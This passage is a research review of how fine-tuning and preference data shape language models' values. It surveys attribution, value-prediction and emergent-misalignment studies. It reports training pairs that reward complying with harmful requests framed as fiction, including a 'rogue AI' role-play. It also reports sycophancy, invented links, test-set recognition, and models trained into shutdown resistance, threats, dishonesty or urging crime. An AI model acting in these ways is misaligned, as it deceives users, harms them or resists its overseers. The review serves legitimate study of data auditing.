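However, the model may also have learned something simpler, such as being less certain about every survey question. In a test with all the topics mixed together, Jo rescaled the original model's probabilities, using the same setting for every question. This added no information about anyone's opinions, but it reduced the average distance from the public's answers from 0.22 to 0.17. Fine-tuning reduced it to 0.13 on new questions, so more than half of that improvement could come from better-calibrated confidence. The larger gains between related topics suggest that some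 opinions also carried over from one topic to another.

Jo's results give some support to Solaiman and Dennison's suspicion that training can change answers on subjects a dataset doesn't cover. A dataset with plenty about the pandemic could change a model's answers about trust in government, even if it contains nothing on that subject.

### The influence of the starting model

Base models already differ before post-training. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2026) tracked open models through reinforcement learning and used a cognitive science model of polite speech to estimate how the models weighed competing goals. The largest changes came early in training, as they did in Bhatia and colleagues' experiment. The choice of base model and pretraining data had more lasting effects than the choice of feedback dataset or alignment method.

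The study's comparison is with feedback data, where the value gap is often small, so this need not conflict with the finding that SFT data quickly sets a model's stances. Bhatia and colleagues' results also suggest that the base model matters more when the SFT data pushes less strongly toward a stance. WildChat raised the neutral share on immigration by 0.31 to 0.38 in all four models, while Alpaca raised support by 0.15 in one model and only 0.01 in another.

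Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they started with instruction-tuned models, which had already been through post-training, instead of base models. After SFT on the party questions, the agreement scores from the two starting points differed by only 0.02 on average. The gap was larger when DPO or GRPO followed. Earlier preferences therefore seem to matter most when later training changes them only weakly.

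### Teaching one value changes others

A developer who wants a more empathetic model might train it on pairs of answers in which the more empathetic one was preferred. Arora and colleagues did this for each of the 15 values they had counted in preference datasets. Training on one value also led models to express related values, and sometimes contrasting ones. Training on positive values made the models safer. But training on any of the 15 values made them use more human-like language and become more validating and sycophantic (inclined to flatter or agree with users).

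Since every value had this effect, the cause is probably something the training examples shared, such as a warm conversational style, rather than any particular value. An auditor who counted examples of fairness or honesty wouldn't have predicted the effect.

Jo found a stranger side effect after training the same small model on *Family Feud*, a game show in which contestants guess the most popular answers to survey questions. When asked for a joke, the model consistently gave the set-up, such as "Why did the scarecrow win an award?", and then stopped. The answers in the dataset were only a few words long, so the model had learned to stop early, which nothing in the dataset's subject matter would suggest.

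### How much does each factor explain?

When an SFT dataset covers a question, its answers largely determine the opinion the model learns on that question. Changing only the answers moved Llama 3.1 8B's agreement with Democrats from 0.00 to 0.99. Coverage mainly affects the strength of this effect, not its direction. Opinions can also spread to questions that the dataset doesn't contain.

The training algorithm matters most in later stages. Chalkidis claims that it matters much less than the choice of objectives and data, which seems about right for SFT on a base model but not for a model that already has strong preferences. The all-Republican model became Democratic when given only Democratic answers with SFT or DPO, but stayed Republican with GRPO.

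The starting model's share of the effect is the hardest to estimate because it depends on the other factors. It seems small when a developer uses SFT on answers that consistently take one stance, and large when the developer uses preference data with a small value gap or a method that relies on the model's own answers. The trained models in the two main experiments had at most 8 billion parameters, so the balance between factors could be different in the largest commercial systems.

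An auditor would do best to start with the stances in the SFT answers and then compare the paired answers in the preference data. If the developer began with someone else's post-trained model, the auditor should also test that model's opinions before the new training begins.

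## Can the effect on values be predicted before training?

Researchers can partly predict how a dataset will affect a model's values. They can predict fairly well from a preference dataset whether training on it will make a model refuse less, and which styles of answer will become more common. Their predictions about particular values are much less reliable. Finding the examples that seem to push a model towards a behaviour doesn't always help them remove that behaviour.

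### Describing, tracing and predicting

Most of the audits so far describe a dataset. Such a description is hard to disprove by observing the trained model, because a finding that 2% of HH concerns justice is compatible with almost anything the model might do. A prediction made before training can be checked against the model's behavior.

Tracing, also known as training data attribution, is easier because it starts from a behaviour the trained model already shows. The researcher scores each training example by how much it seems to have contributed to that behaviour, removes the highest-scoring ones and retrains the model. Xiao and Aranguri (2026) of Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, did this for OLMo 2 7B in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*. After DPO, the model complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused, but only when they came with an instruction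 about format. One example was a request for a message of no more than 50 words spreading lies about a competitor.

The method uses activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text. Xiao and Aranguri collected 150 requests that the model refused before DPO and complied with afterwards. They averaged the differences between the activations for the two answers, which gave a direction from refusal to compliance. They then subtracted the rejected answer's activations from the chosen answer's for each of the 378,000 preference pairs, and ranked the pairs by how closely this difference pointed in that direction.

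Removing the top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, and retraining cut harmful compliance by 63%. Swapping the labels on those pairs cut it by 78%, but slightly worsened performance in mathematics. Twenty language models wrote the answers in the dataset, and leaving out the answers from the worst four cut harmful compliance by 84%. Scoring all the pairs cost about $30 in computing, compared with $500 for a language model judge. The judge did better when the researchers removed only a few pairs, but worse when they removed 30,000.

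But tracing doesn't explain why the effect of these pairs outweighed that of others. The lowest-ranked pairs in the same dataset trained the model in the opposite direction, with a refusal chosen over an answer that complied. Every behaviour has a highest-scoring example and a lowest-scoring one, whatever the model ends up learning. To predict the outcome, a researcher has to work out the combined effect of all the examples.

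### How Olmo 3's values changed during training

*Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, a 2026 workshop paper by Sun, Conmy and Engels, tries to predict changes across a whole list of values. It studies Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, whose data and intermediate versions are public.

The test of Olmo's values uses 43,960 queries, each of which sets two of 265 values against each other. The values come from the clusters in *Values in the Wild*, and each appears in about 330 queries on average. Every query has 14 example answers written by Claude, seven for each value, running from strongly opposed (0) to strongly in favour (6). A language model uses these examples to place Olmo's answer on both scales. If the answer scores 5 for privacy and 2 for family loyalty, it counts as a win for privacy. A Bradley–Terry model then turns the wins and losses into a score for each value.

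The researchers ran this test after every stage of training. The ranking changed most during the final round of SFT and during DPO. It changed least during reinforcement learning, possibly because that stage rewarded only answers that a program could check. Sun and colleagues found that safety-related values, such as age-appropriateness and sensitivity to trauma, rose during SFT and fell again during DPO. They contrast these values with goal orientation, luxury and sexual freedom. This grouping is rough, and treating luxury as the opposite of safety is debatable.

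Bhatia and colleagues found that preference training rarely changes a model's values, but the paired answers in their standard datasets mostly took similar stances. Olmo 3's preference data includes many pairs in which one answer refuses and the other complies, which may explain the fall during DPO.

### Projecting answers onto values

The prediction needs only the model as it was before DPO and the preference data. It has four steps.

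1. For each pair, subtract the rejected answer's activations from the chosen answer's.
2. For each value, use the example answers from the test to find the direction in which activations move when an answer favours that value.
3. Calculate how far each pair's difference points along each value's direction, and average this over the dataset.
4. Rank the values by their averages. The values at the top should rise most, and those at the bottom should rise least or fall.

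As a formula,

predicted shift for value v = average of (chosen − rejected) · v

where the dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding up the results. Suppose activations had only two numbers and the average difference was (0.5, 1.0). If honesty's direction were (0.6, 0.8), its predicted shift would be 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1. If luxury's direction were (1, 0), its shift would be 0.5. Honesty should then rise more than luxury. The method doesn't establish that either will rise, because the value directions may share a component that nearly any dataset would score well on.

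SFT data has no rejected answers, so the researchers compared each answer in the dataset with the one the model would naturally have given.

Spearman's correlation measures how closely the predicted ranking of changes matches the actual one. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. For Olmo's DPO stage it was 0.741, a strong result for a method that involves no training.

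### One tendency behind many values

However, Sun and colleagues found that most of the change during DPO came from Olmo becoming less likely to refuse. They suspect that their method was mainly detecting this.

The test makes the problem worse, because for some values the most favourable example answers are nearly all refusals. For example, a model can show the greatest respect for intellectual property by declining to copy something. The researchers gave each value a refusal score, the share of its most favourable examples that refuse, and compared these scores with the value rankings of 12 leading models. Many of the rankings closely matched the refusal scores. Claude models tended to rank high-refusal values near the top, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 did the reverse.

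If a single tendency to refuse drove all 265 changes, the correlation of 0.741 would be less impressive, because it would be closer to one correct guess than to 265. Getting the direction of that tendency right would put the values in roughly the right order, and getting it wrong would roughly reverse the order.

The team later rewrote the test with milder queries and no refusals among the examples. Changes in values still followed the old refusal scores to some extent, so the values may all be related to safety more broadly. In some of the models they trained, the method predicted more of the change in values than refusal could explain. But they describe their results overall as somewhat inconclusive, which seems right.

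The paper's other experiments help show when prediction works. Using only 1% of a dataset gave similar predictions, so whatever the method detects must be spread throughout the data. Text embeddings predicted better than activations on SFT data, but worse on preference data. They also missed that training on a dataset of buggy code lowered some safety-related values, because the dataset's embeddings resemble those of ordinary programming. A topic count would presumably have missed this effect too. Predictions from the model's own activations correlated moderately with the actual changes in values.

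The method failed on the harmlessness part of HH. The chosen answers there are safer than the rejected ones, so the method predicted that training would make Olmo safer, but training made it less safe. Chehbouni and colleagues found that few of the chosen answers were acceptable. These answers were much worse than what Olmo would have written itself, which the formula leaves out.

Swapping the preference labels exposed another weakness in the formula, which predicts that the original and swapped labels will change a model's values equally in opposite directions. The researchers trained Olmo on 16,000 of its preference pairs, and then on the same pairs with the labels swapped. The swapped version, which favoured refusals, changed the model's values more, apparently because strengthening the caution Olmo had learned in SFT was easier than undoing it.

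### Crossing prompts with features of answers

In June 2026, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues at Goodfire published a more detailed approach in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. They studied Dolci's preference data, about 260,000 pairs, and, like Movva and colleagues, used a sparse autoencoder to find how chosen and rejected answers differ. But they trained their autoencoder on the activations of the model they were about to train further, then trained that model to check their predictions.

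One version of the method begins with prompts. It groups features that tend to be active on the same prompts, such as requests for taboo fiction. It takes the pairs whose prompts fit the group best and calculates

average shift in this group − average shift everywhere else

where the shift is how much more strongly the chosen answer expresses some feature than the rejected one does. Suppose the shift for refusal is −0.30 on requests for taboo fiction and −0.05 elsewhere. The result is −0.25, so the labels penalise refusal more on these prompts than on others. Subtracting the shift elsewhere matters because chosen answers might simply be longer in general, and longer answers tend to activate more features.

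The other version starts with the answers, grouping pairs by the features that appear in either one, regardless of which won. It then checks which side the labels favoured. Grouping pairs by the winning answer's features would have made the result circular. The 814 groups of features and 512 groups of pairs give over 400,000 combinations, and the researchers kept those whose effect had the same sign in both halves of the data. A chance effect would pass that check half the time, so the size of an effect is a better guide to whether it is real.

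Bhalla and colleagues tested the predictions on Llama 3.1 8B. They took the model after SFT on Dolci, trained it with DPO, and compared how it answered Dolci prompts before and after. The answer-based predictions had an R² of 0.9, meaning they accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much different groups of features changed. The prompt-based predictions had an R² of 0.58, which the researchers say is unsurprising because many of the prompt groups each make up only about 0.1% of the data, or roughly 260 pairs.

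An R² of 0.9 is very good, but it applies only to changes in features on prompts from the same dataset. It doesn't mean that Goodfire can predict 90% of a model's general behaviour, or which values the model will hold. Goodfire's announcement, *Predictive Data Debugging*, gives only the higher figure. Goodfire has a commercial reason to present the results favourably, since it is building the method into Silico, a platform for developers, and invites readers to sign up.

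### What the method found in Dolci

The most serious finding was that Dolci contains pairs that reward compliance with harmful requests, often when the request has a fictional setting. In one, the user asks the model to play a rogue AI in a world without ethics and find someone selling a certain substance. The chosen answer complies and the rejected one refuses. This is consistent with the fall in safety-related values that Sun and colleagues measured in Olmo 3.

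The prompt-based version also found four odder patterns.

- Chosen answers to confused physics questions often began by praising the user. DPO barely changed the model's scores on general tests of sycophancy, so those tests would have missed this.
- When users asked for resources on sensitive subjects, the chosen answers tended to include web links. After DPO, the model produced many more links, and nearly all of them were invented.
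- Some pairs taught the model to recognise well-known test datasets, which could make its scores on those tests less reliable.
- One group consisted of fan fiction in which characters bathe in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills the fish. The chosen answers wrote the scene and the rejected ones declined.

The best argument for the method is that it finds surprises like the last of these, which a list of values drawn up in advance would have left out.

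### Fixing the data or the training

Bhalla and colleagues then tried to stop the models from learning these behaviours. Filtering removed the 5% of pairs in which the rejected answer refused much more clearly than the chosen one. Reward shaping kept every pair but changed how much each one influenced training, by adding a term to DPO's formula:

σ(DPO margin + λ × (refusal in chosen − refusal in rejected))

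The DPO margin starts at zero and measures how far the model has shifted towards the chosen answer. DPO gives a pair more weight when σ(margin + added term) is far below 1. Suppose λ is −2, the chosen answer scores −1 for refusal and the rejected one scores +1. The added term is then +4 and σ(4) is 0.98, so the pair counts as almost fully learned and gets about 4% of its usual initial weight. If the refusal is the chosen answer instead, the added term is −4 and the pair gets nearly double its usual initial weight.

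The table shows how often models gave harmful responses on safety tests and how often they answered a set of harmless requests. The Tülu 3 model was trained on its own preference data rather than Dolci.

| Model | Measure | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | DPO with filtering | DPO with reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful responses | 15.7% | 21.7% | 15.6% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harmless requests answered | 88.8% | 98.8% | 96.0% | 84.4% |
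| Olmo 3 7B | Harmful responses | 12.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Harmless requests answered | 89.6% | 98.0% | 93.2% | 80.4% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Harmful responses | 9.0% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Harmless requests answered | 90.0% | 100% | 97.6% | 96.4% |
| Tülu 3 70B | Harmful responses | 7.4% | 19.7% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Tülu 3 70B | Harmless requests answered | 88.4% | 97.6% | 94.0% | 85.6% |

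Neither fix lowered general ability by more than about one percentage point compared with ordinary DPO. Bhalla and colleagues prefer reward shaping, which reduced harmful responses the most, but it also made three of the four models answer fewer harmless requests than before DPO. Filtering left all four models at least slightly better on both measures than before DPO, so it looks like the better choice for most uses. These results come from the best settings the researchers found for each fix, so a developer might do somewhat worse on a first attempt.

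They also tried steering, which alters the model's activations during training, and inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour so that the model doesn't learn to behave that way in general. Steering was less effective, and inoculation prompting didn't consistently improve safety.

The narrower behaviours were much harder to prevent. For each one, the table shows the best result from the fixes tried on Llama 3.1 8B, measured with 100 test prompts.

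| Behaviour | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | Best fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies a test dataset from its description | 8% | 25% | 23% |
| Writes the odd fan fiction (average score) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 |
| Gives links that don't work (total) | 37 | 412 | 354 |
| Praises physics questions (average score) | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 |

The researchers did better with traits they had planted themselves. They rewrote about 5% of the data so that answers kept mentioning goblins, and the trained model then did so in about half its responses to one set of tests. All four types of fix reduced this. The experiment is better evidence that Goodfire can fix a known fault than that it can find one, because the researchers, according to the paper, built their goblin detector from examples written for the purpose. Goodfire presents the experiment as proof that it can do both.

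Ai2 (2026), the Allen Institute's September account of the work, describes the result a little more cautiously than Goodfire does, as tracing "part of the regression" in safety to particular Dolci examples. It also stresses that Goodfire needed the individual pairs, the training recipes and the copies of Olmo from before and after DPO. The institute promotes open models, so it has a reason to emphasize this, but the point is correct. Without a copy from before DPO, the researchers couldn't have separated the effect of the preference data from that of earlier training.

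### When removing the right examples changes nothing

Rosser and Lee got a much less encouraging result in 2026 when they looked for the SFT examples that caused seven of Olmo 3's behaviours. These included a liberal lean, presenting both sides of an issue, telling users that their feelings are valid, using bold text and refusing harmful requests.

To save money, they trained only a small set of added parameters on about 25,000 examples, 1% of the SFT data for the version of Olmo 3 that reasons before answering. They scored every example for each behaviour using a language model judge and three families of methods based on the model's internals. They then removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25% of examples, retrained the model, and compared it with one trained after removing the same number of examples at random.

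For most behaviours, removing the targeted examples worked no better than removing random ones. Only about 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with words such as "feelings" or "concern", yet removing the top-ranked 10% of examples didn't make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less often. Deleting every bold marker from the data didn't reduce the share of answers with bold text. Training on coding problems alone still produced a liberal lean and a habit of presenting both sides.

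Refusal was the exception. Removing targeted examples reduced it, training on code alone didn't produce it, and adding the highest-scoring examples to the coding data restored it.

The scoring methods had some success in a control experiment. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, with 6,000 ordinary ones. The trained model gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing 6,000 random examples lowered this to 13.9%, but removing the 6,000 that the judge scored highest lowered it to zero. The judge had correctly identified 97% of the financial examples. Its prompt listed deference, hedging and uncritical compliance as things to look for, whatever the target behaviour was. Those criteria suit bad advice better than the use of bold text, so a more specific prompt might have found more of the relevant SFT examples.

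Rosser and Lee favour the explanation that SFT mostly brought out behaviours the model had already learned. Before SFT, Olmo 3 has an extra training stage on 100 billion tokens that include instructions and worked reasoning. During this stage it may learn what a typical assistant is like, so that almost any SFT data leads it to adopt the full range of that assistant's behaviours. They tested this by giving the model from before SFT the beginning of an answer and letting it finish. For most of the behaviours, it continued much as the fully trained model did. The exceptions were refusing requests and validating feelings, which SFT probably did teach. When they started from a version without the extra stage, filtering worked somewhat better.

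### What could reconcile the results

The studies' results are more consistent than their headlines suggest, because the clearest successes all involve refusal. Sun and colleagues mostly predicted changes in refusal, Goodfire's most effective fixes were for refusal, and refusal was the only behaviour Rosser and Lee could filter out. Refusals are easy to recognise, and preference data often pairs a refusal directly with a response that doesn't refuse.

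A behaviour can also be both easy to predict and hard to filter out because its signal is spread throughout the data. Suppose each example pushes a model towards some behaviour by 1 unit on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A random 1% of 260,000 examples would estimate that average to within about 0.02 units, so an auditor could predict the effect from very little data. But removing the 10% of examples with the strongest push would lower the average only from 1 to about 0.8. If instead 5% of examples pushed by 20 units and the rest didn't push at all, the average would still be 1, but removing the strongest 10% would lower it to zero. The financial advice in the control experiment was closer to the second case.

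The fan fiction doesn't fit this explanation, because it was concentrated in a small group of pairs, and filtering out those pairs didn't stop the model from writing more of it. Bhalla and colleagues found many more similar stories in the SFT data, so the model may have needed only a general push towards compliance from DPO to write more of them. An auditor who looked at the preference data alone would have overestimated how much those few pairs mattered.

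The type of training probably matters too. A preference pair mostly teaches the difference between its two answers, while an SFT example also teaches tone, layout and the fact that an assistant is speaking. The choice of SFT data clearly matters, since Bhatia and colleagues' models took quite different stances after training on WildChat than after training on Alpaca. But that experiment replaced the entire dataset, whereas removing the most neutral tenth of WildChat would have left plenty of neutral answers.

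Rosser and Lee's model was also not fully trained in some respects, and gave a usable answer in only 49% of cases, compared with 98% for the published Olmo 3. A full training run might teach more of these behaviours directly and make them easier to filter, although nobody has shown that it would.

A more convincing test of prediction would separate values from refusal. Researchers could take several datasets whose paired answers never refuse, write down which values each should strengthen in the same starting model, and then train a separate copy of the model on each. They could compare their predictions with those of a language model that had only read a sample of the pairs. If the researchers' predictions were more accurate on values such as honesty or respect for tradition, that would be much stronger evidence than another high correlation on a test that counts refusal as a value.

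## What do audits of subject matter miss?

A topic audit is most useful when data about a subject mainly affects what a model says about that subject, but the effects often spread much further. Training on code can make a model praise dictators, and training on lists of numbers can change its favourite animal. The way an author writes about a subject can also change what the model learns. An auditor could not predict any of these effects from a list of topics, even an accurate one.

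### Insecure code and bad advice

In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code that the requests never asked for (*Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, recounts that the model began praising dictators and recommending crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions selected by the researchers and 6% of the time on 48 preregistered questions. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so gibberish didn't count.

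*Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that neither of two control datasets had the same effect as the original. One used secure code, and the other used insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes, such as a security course. The code in the educational version was nearly identical to the original, so the apparent purpose of the code must have mattered. A topic count would probably put all three datasets under programming.

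The educational control doesn't work in every model, though. When Nadaf trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same data, the insecure-code versions gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time and the educational versions 4.5% to 8.0%. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the original effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, so the rates for GPT-4o shouldn't be taken as typical.

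The effect also occurs outside code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) generated questions in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to each. Training GPT-4o on the wrong answers in any field made it broadly misaligned, while training on the correct ones didn't. After training on bad car advice, the model told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme.

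Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than cartoonish ones and are harder for auditors to spot. In a set of 6,000 health examples, mild misalignment appeared when only a quarter of the answers were wrong. For code, three-quarters of the answers had to be wrong.

### Why narrow data has broad effects

Wang and colleagues think this happens because a model learns from its pretraining text to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious and sarcastic ones. Bad advice is more likely to come from such a character, so training on it strengthens the character, along with the rest of its behaviour.

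Researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after training. One feature, which is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, became more active in every misaligned model. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models and traced them to web texts about villains and domination. Nadaf removed a related set of directions from a model's activations throughout training, and misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the data, so the intervention may have blocked other learning as well as the adoption of a character.

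Li, Dai and colleagues at the University of Chicago (2026) disagree. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, they argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, in which a model behaves worst on prompts that resemble its training data. Before any fine-tuning, they measured the distance between each test prompt and the average training prompt in the model's activations. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between this distance and how evil the trained model's answers were averaged −0.73. Models that had only been told to act evil showed no such pattern. Changing the format of the training data without changing its content cut misalignment by 52.5% on average, and data in the form of advice did more harm than data in the form of code.

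The correlation looks stronger than it would for single prompts, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best-performing layer of each model. Their main measure uses the training prompts but not the answers, so correct and incorrect answers to the same questions would produce the same distances. The measure can help predict where bad data will do harm, but an auditor has to identify the bad data some other way.

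Both explanations may be partly right, since training could strengthen a malicious character mainly on prompts like those in the dataset. In either case, an auditor needs to look beyond topic and check whether the answers are correct and what purpose they seem to serve.

### A preference for cats in a list of numbers

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that doesn't mention it. Cloud and colleagues, who described it in 2025, told a teacher model to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the numbers and trained a student model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the teacher's. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a Qwen model. In one setting, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

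A topic audit of this data would correctly find only numbers. In the experiment by Liu, Xu and colleagues, students picked up small opinion shifts from their teachers' mathematics solutions, which may be a weaker version of the same effect.

But the effect is fragile. Cloud and colleagues didn't find it between models that started from different random parameters, and in the Qwen model they tested, it appeared for only four animals. Nief and colleagues produced it for more animals, but never for dolphins, and not at all in Llama 3.1. It also depended on the system prompt, the instruction a model receives before the user's first message. When they removed the system prompt they had used in training, the figure for wolves fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the model's parameters instead of using LoRA, which trains only a small added set and takes less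 compute. They concluded that the effect was an artefact of LoRA.

That conclusion now looks too strong. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found the effect when they trained all parameters. They also found a much weaker effect between models with different starting parameters, pretraining data, sizes and architectures. When teacher and student came from the same small model, 97% of students preferred the animal more than every control student did, and their median gain was 35.3 percentage points. When the starting parameters and the order of the pretraining data both differed, only 19% exceeded every control, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Some of the largest gains between different models came after training long enough to damage the student's general language ability.

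The risk therefore seems greatest when developers train a model on answers from a closely related model, such as an earlier version of itself. Still, Tang and colleagues cite two other 2026 studies in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary text, which is closer to a real SFT dataset than a list of numbers is. Researchers in both studies had removed any mention of the preference from the text.

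An auditor could not easily find the signal by looking harder, either. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with numbers drawn at random, keeping only how often each number occurred. In the smallest models, this preserved 40% to 92% of the effect. A statistical test might therefore show that the numbers were unusual, but an auditor could not tell from them that the unusual part meant "wolf".

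### Asserting a view or describing a scene

In *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) kept the subject fixed and varied the writing. They made 1,000 pairs of short passages about animals, and the passages in each pair differ in one of ten features. In one pair, the first passage says there is a moral duty to free animals trapped in ventilation systems because neglecting them is cruel. The second says there is a protocol for freeing them because they might block or contaminate the system.

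For each feature, they trained a model on the 100 passages that had it and another on the 100 that didn't. They did this five times with each of two base models. The test had 50 questions, each with a pro-welfare answer and an alternative that used nearly the same vocabulary. The preference score was

average log-probability per token of the pro-welfare answer − average log-probability per token of the alternative

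The table shows how much higher or lower the score was after training on passages with the feature than after training on passages without it.

| Feature of the passages | Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | +0.192 | +0.013 (not significant) |
| Moral vocabulary | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Emotion words | +0.171 | +0.043 (not significant) |
| Evaluative adjectives | +0.164 | +0.039 (not significant) |
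| Narrative structure | +0.162 | +0.029 |
| Severe harm | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Present tense and "right now" | +0.069 | +0.069 |
| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064 | −0.072 |
| Hedging | −0.142 | −0.095 |

Writing in the first person made no significant difference. Brazilek and Dunn conclude that a model learns a position from text that asserts it, but learns only the scene from descriptive text.

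The result for moral vocabulary supports this, although those passages differ in their reasons for freeing the animal as well as in style. The results for certainty and hedging fit less well. In the published examples, those passages differ over whether sensors have confirmed that an animal is in the shaft, which isn't a moral question. Brazilek and Dunn also acknowledge that the pro-welfare answers in their test tend to be more declarative and the alternatives more concessive, so a model trained on hedged sentences might prefer the alternatives for their grammar.

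Both models already favoured the pro-welfare answer on 48 of the 50 questions, and most of the training lowered Llama's score. It fell from 0.77 to 0.66 after training on the hedged passages, all of which were about animals. Adding those passages would improve a dataset's coverage of animal welfare by a topic count, but in this experiment they weakened the model's preference for pro-welfare answers.

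The training sets were tiny, and the researchers measured the probabilities of prewritten answers rather than what the models would write. Brazilek works for an organisation that wants AI to be more compassionate, and the paper includes writing advice for animal-welfare advocates. The broad idea that manner matters seems plausible, but it needs testing on larger datasets and ordinary chatbot answers.

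### Reading the data and guessing what it will do

An obvious remedy is to read the examples instead of counting their topics. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They assembled 6,575 small SFT datasets, most with about 150 examples. Each dataset made a model more likely to show one of eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, approving of drunk driving, threatening the user and answering as if it were the nineteenth century. Many of the datasets look ordinary. One has friendly answers about what to do with a rotisserie chicken and how to explain "carry the one" to a child. A small model trained on it told someone who had drunk two glasses of wine that they could definitely drive home.

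The researchers then asked people who work in machine learning to read some of the datasets and pick which of the eight behaviours each one would cause. After excluding four people who failed an attention check, they had 168 guesses from 21 people about 64 datasets. The guesses were right 63% of the time, against 50% by chance. Chance was that high because most datasets caused several of the behaviours and any of them counted as correct. When only the behaviour each dataset was selected for counted as correct, people were right 21% of the time, against 12.5% by chance.

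GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model, did better, scoring 86% on the first measure and 57% on the second. Much of the gap arose because, when the model missed the intended behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 43 of the 64 datasets also caused. Someone who gave that answer for every dataset without reading any would have scored 67% on the first measure, higher than the human experts. The second score is therefore better evidence than the first that the model can detect something in the data that people miss.

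Few things made the human readers more accurate, but they were right more often when they felt confident and when the data looked unnatural. Among datasets that were about equally surprising to the auditor models, people beat chance by 22 points on the least natural and by 7 points on the most natural. Using a larger language model didn't reliably improve the predictions.

These numbers shouldn't be applied to ordinary datasets, because the researchers searched for examples whose effects were hard to foresee. Many of the effects were also small. After training on one dataset that was counted as causing threats, the model made threats in 3 of 96 answers. Some effects didn't recur when the researchers trained the model again. But the problem has also occurred in a deployed model. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that training on a business-skills dataset made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

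### Looking inside the trained model

An effect that isn't visible in the data may still be detectable in the trained model. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues studied 33 models fine-tuned for one narrow purpose, such as believing a false fact about baking or giving risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. They translated this difference into words, and added it to the model's activations to see what the model would write. For a model that had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

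An agent based on GPT-5 received these activation results and could also ask both versions of the model five questions. It identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that could ask 50 questions but had no activation results did so for only 39%. The method is especially useful for the number lists, where it can reveal the preference without anyone having to think of asking about animals.

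The method works much less well on the kind of data that developers normally use. The traces seem to arise because all the training examples have something in common, since they shrank when the researchers mixed in even a tenth as much unrelated text. With equal amounts of training examples and unrelated text, the agents' descriptions scored no more than 2 out of 5 on average. The broad training that turns a base model into a chatbot left little or nothing to detect.

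Looking for a known feature may work better on mixed data. Wang and colleagues found that their malicious-character feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while their tests of the model's answers still showed no misalignment. But they had found the feature by studying models they already knew to be misaligned, so an auditor can't use this method to look for a problem that nobody has described.

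### Why count topics at all?

Topic audits are still worth doing because they are cheap, don't require training a model, and find problems that these experiments don't address. An auditor who looked for malicious characters in HH's activations wouldn't learn that HH's questions about Muslims come disproportionately from people trying to provoke a chatbot. Testing a finished model wouldn't show that it had never seen an example about caring for an elderly parent, unless somebody thought to ask about that and the answer was poor.

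Most of the alarming cases are also artificial. Few developers would fine-tune a general assistant on nothing but insecure code, and a topic audit would at least reveal it if one did. Fine-tuning on about 120 examples of secure code also removed nearly all of the emergent misalignment from GPT-4o.

This argument strongly supports topic audits as a first step, but only weakly supports using them to declare a dataset safe. The datasets in Ye and colleagues' collection can cover recipes, printers and Napoleon in sensible proportions and still have unwanted effects. Several other tests should accompany a topic count, roughly in order of cost.

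1. Check whether the answers are right. People who know the subject should read a sample from every topic where a mistake could do harm, and note whether each answer seems meant to help the user.
2. Record which model wrote the answers and test that model's opinions. This matters most if it is closely related to the model that the developer plans to train.
3. Measure stance and hedging within each topic.
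4. Ask a language model to read a large sample and describe what the data might teach, without giving it a list of behaviours to choose from. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), GPT-5 sampled 100 to 200 rows of a 1,000-row dataset of business advice and reported that most of them urged people to trust their instincts over evidence. "Business" would be the obvious topic label for that dataset.
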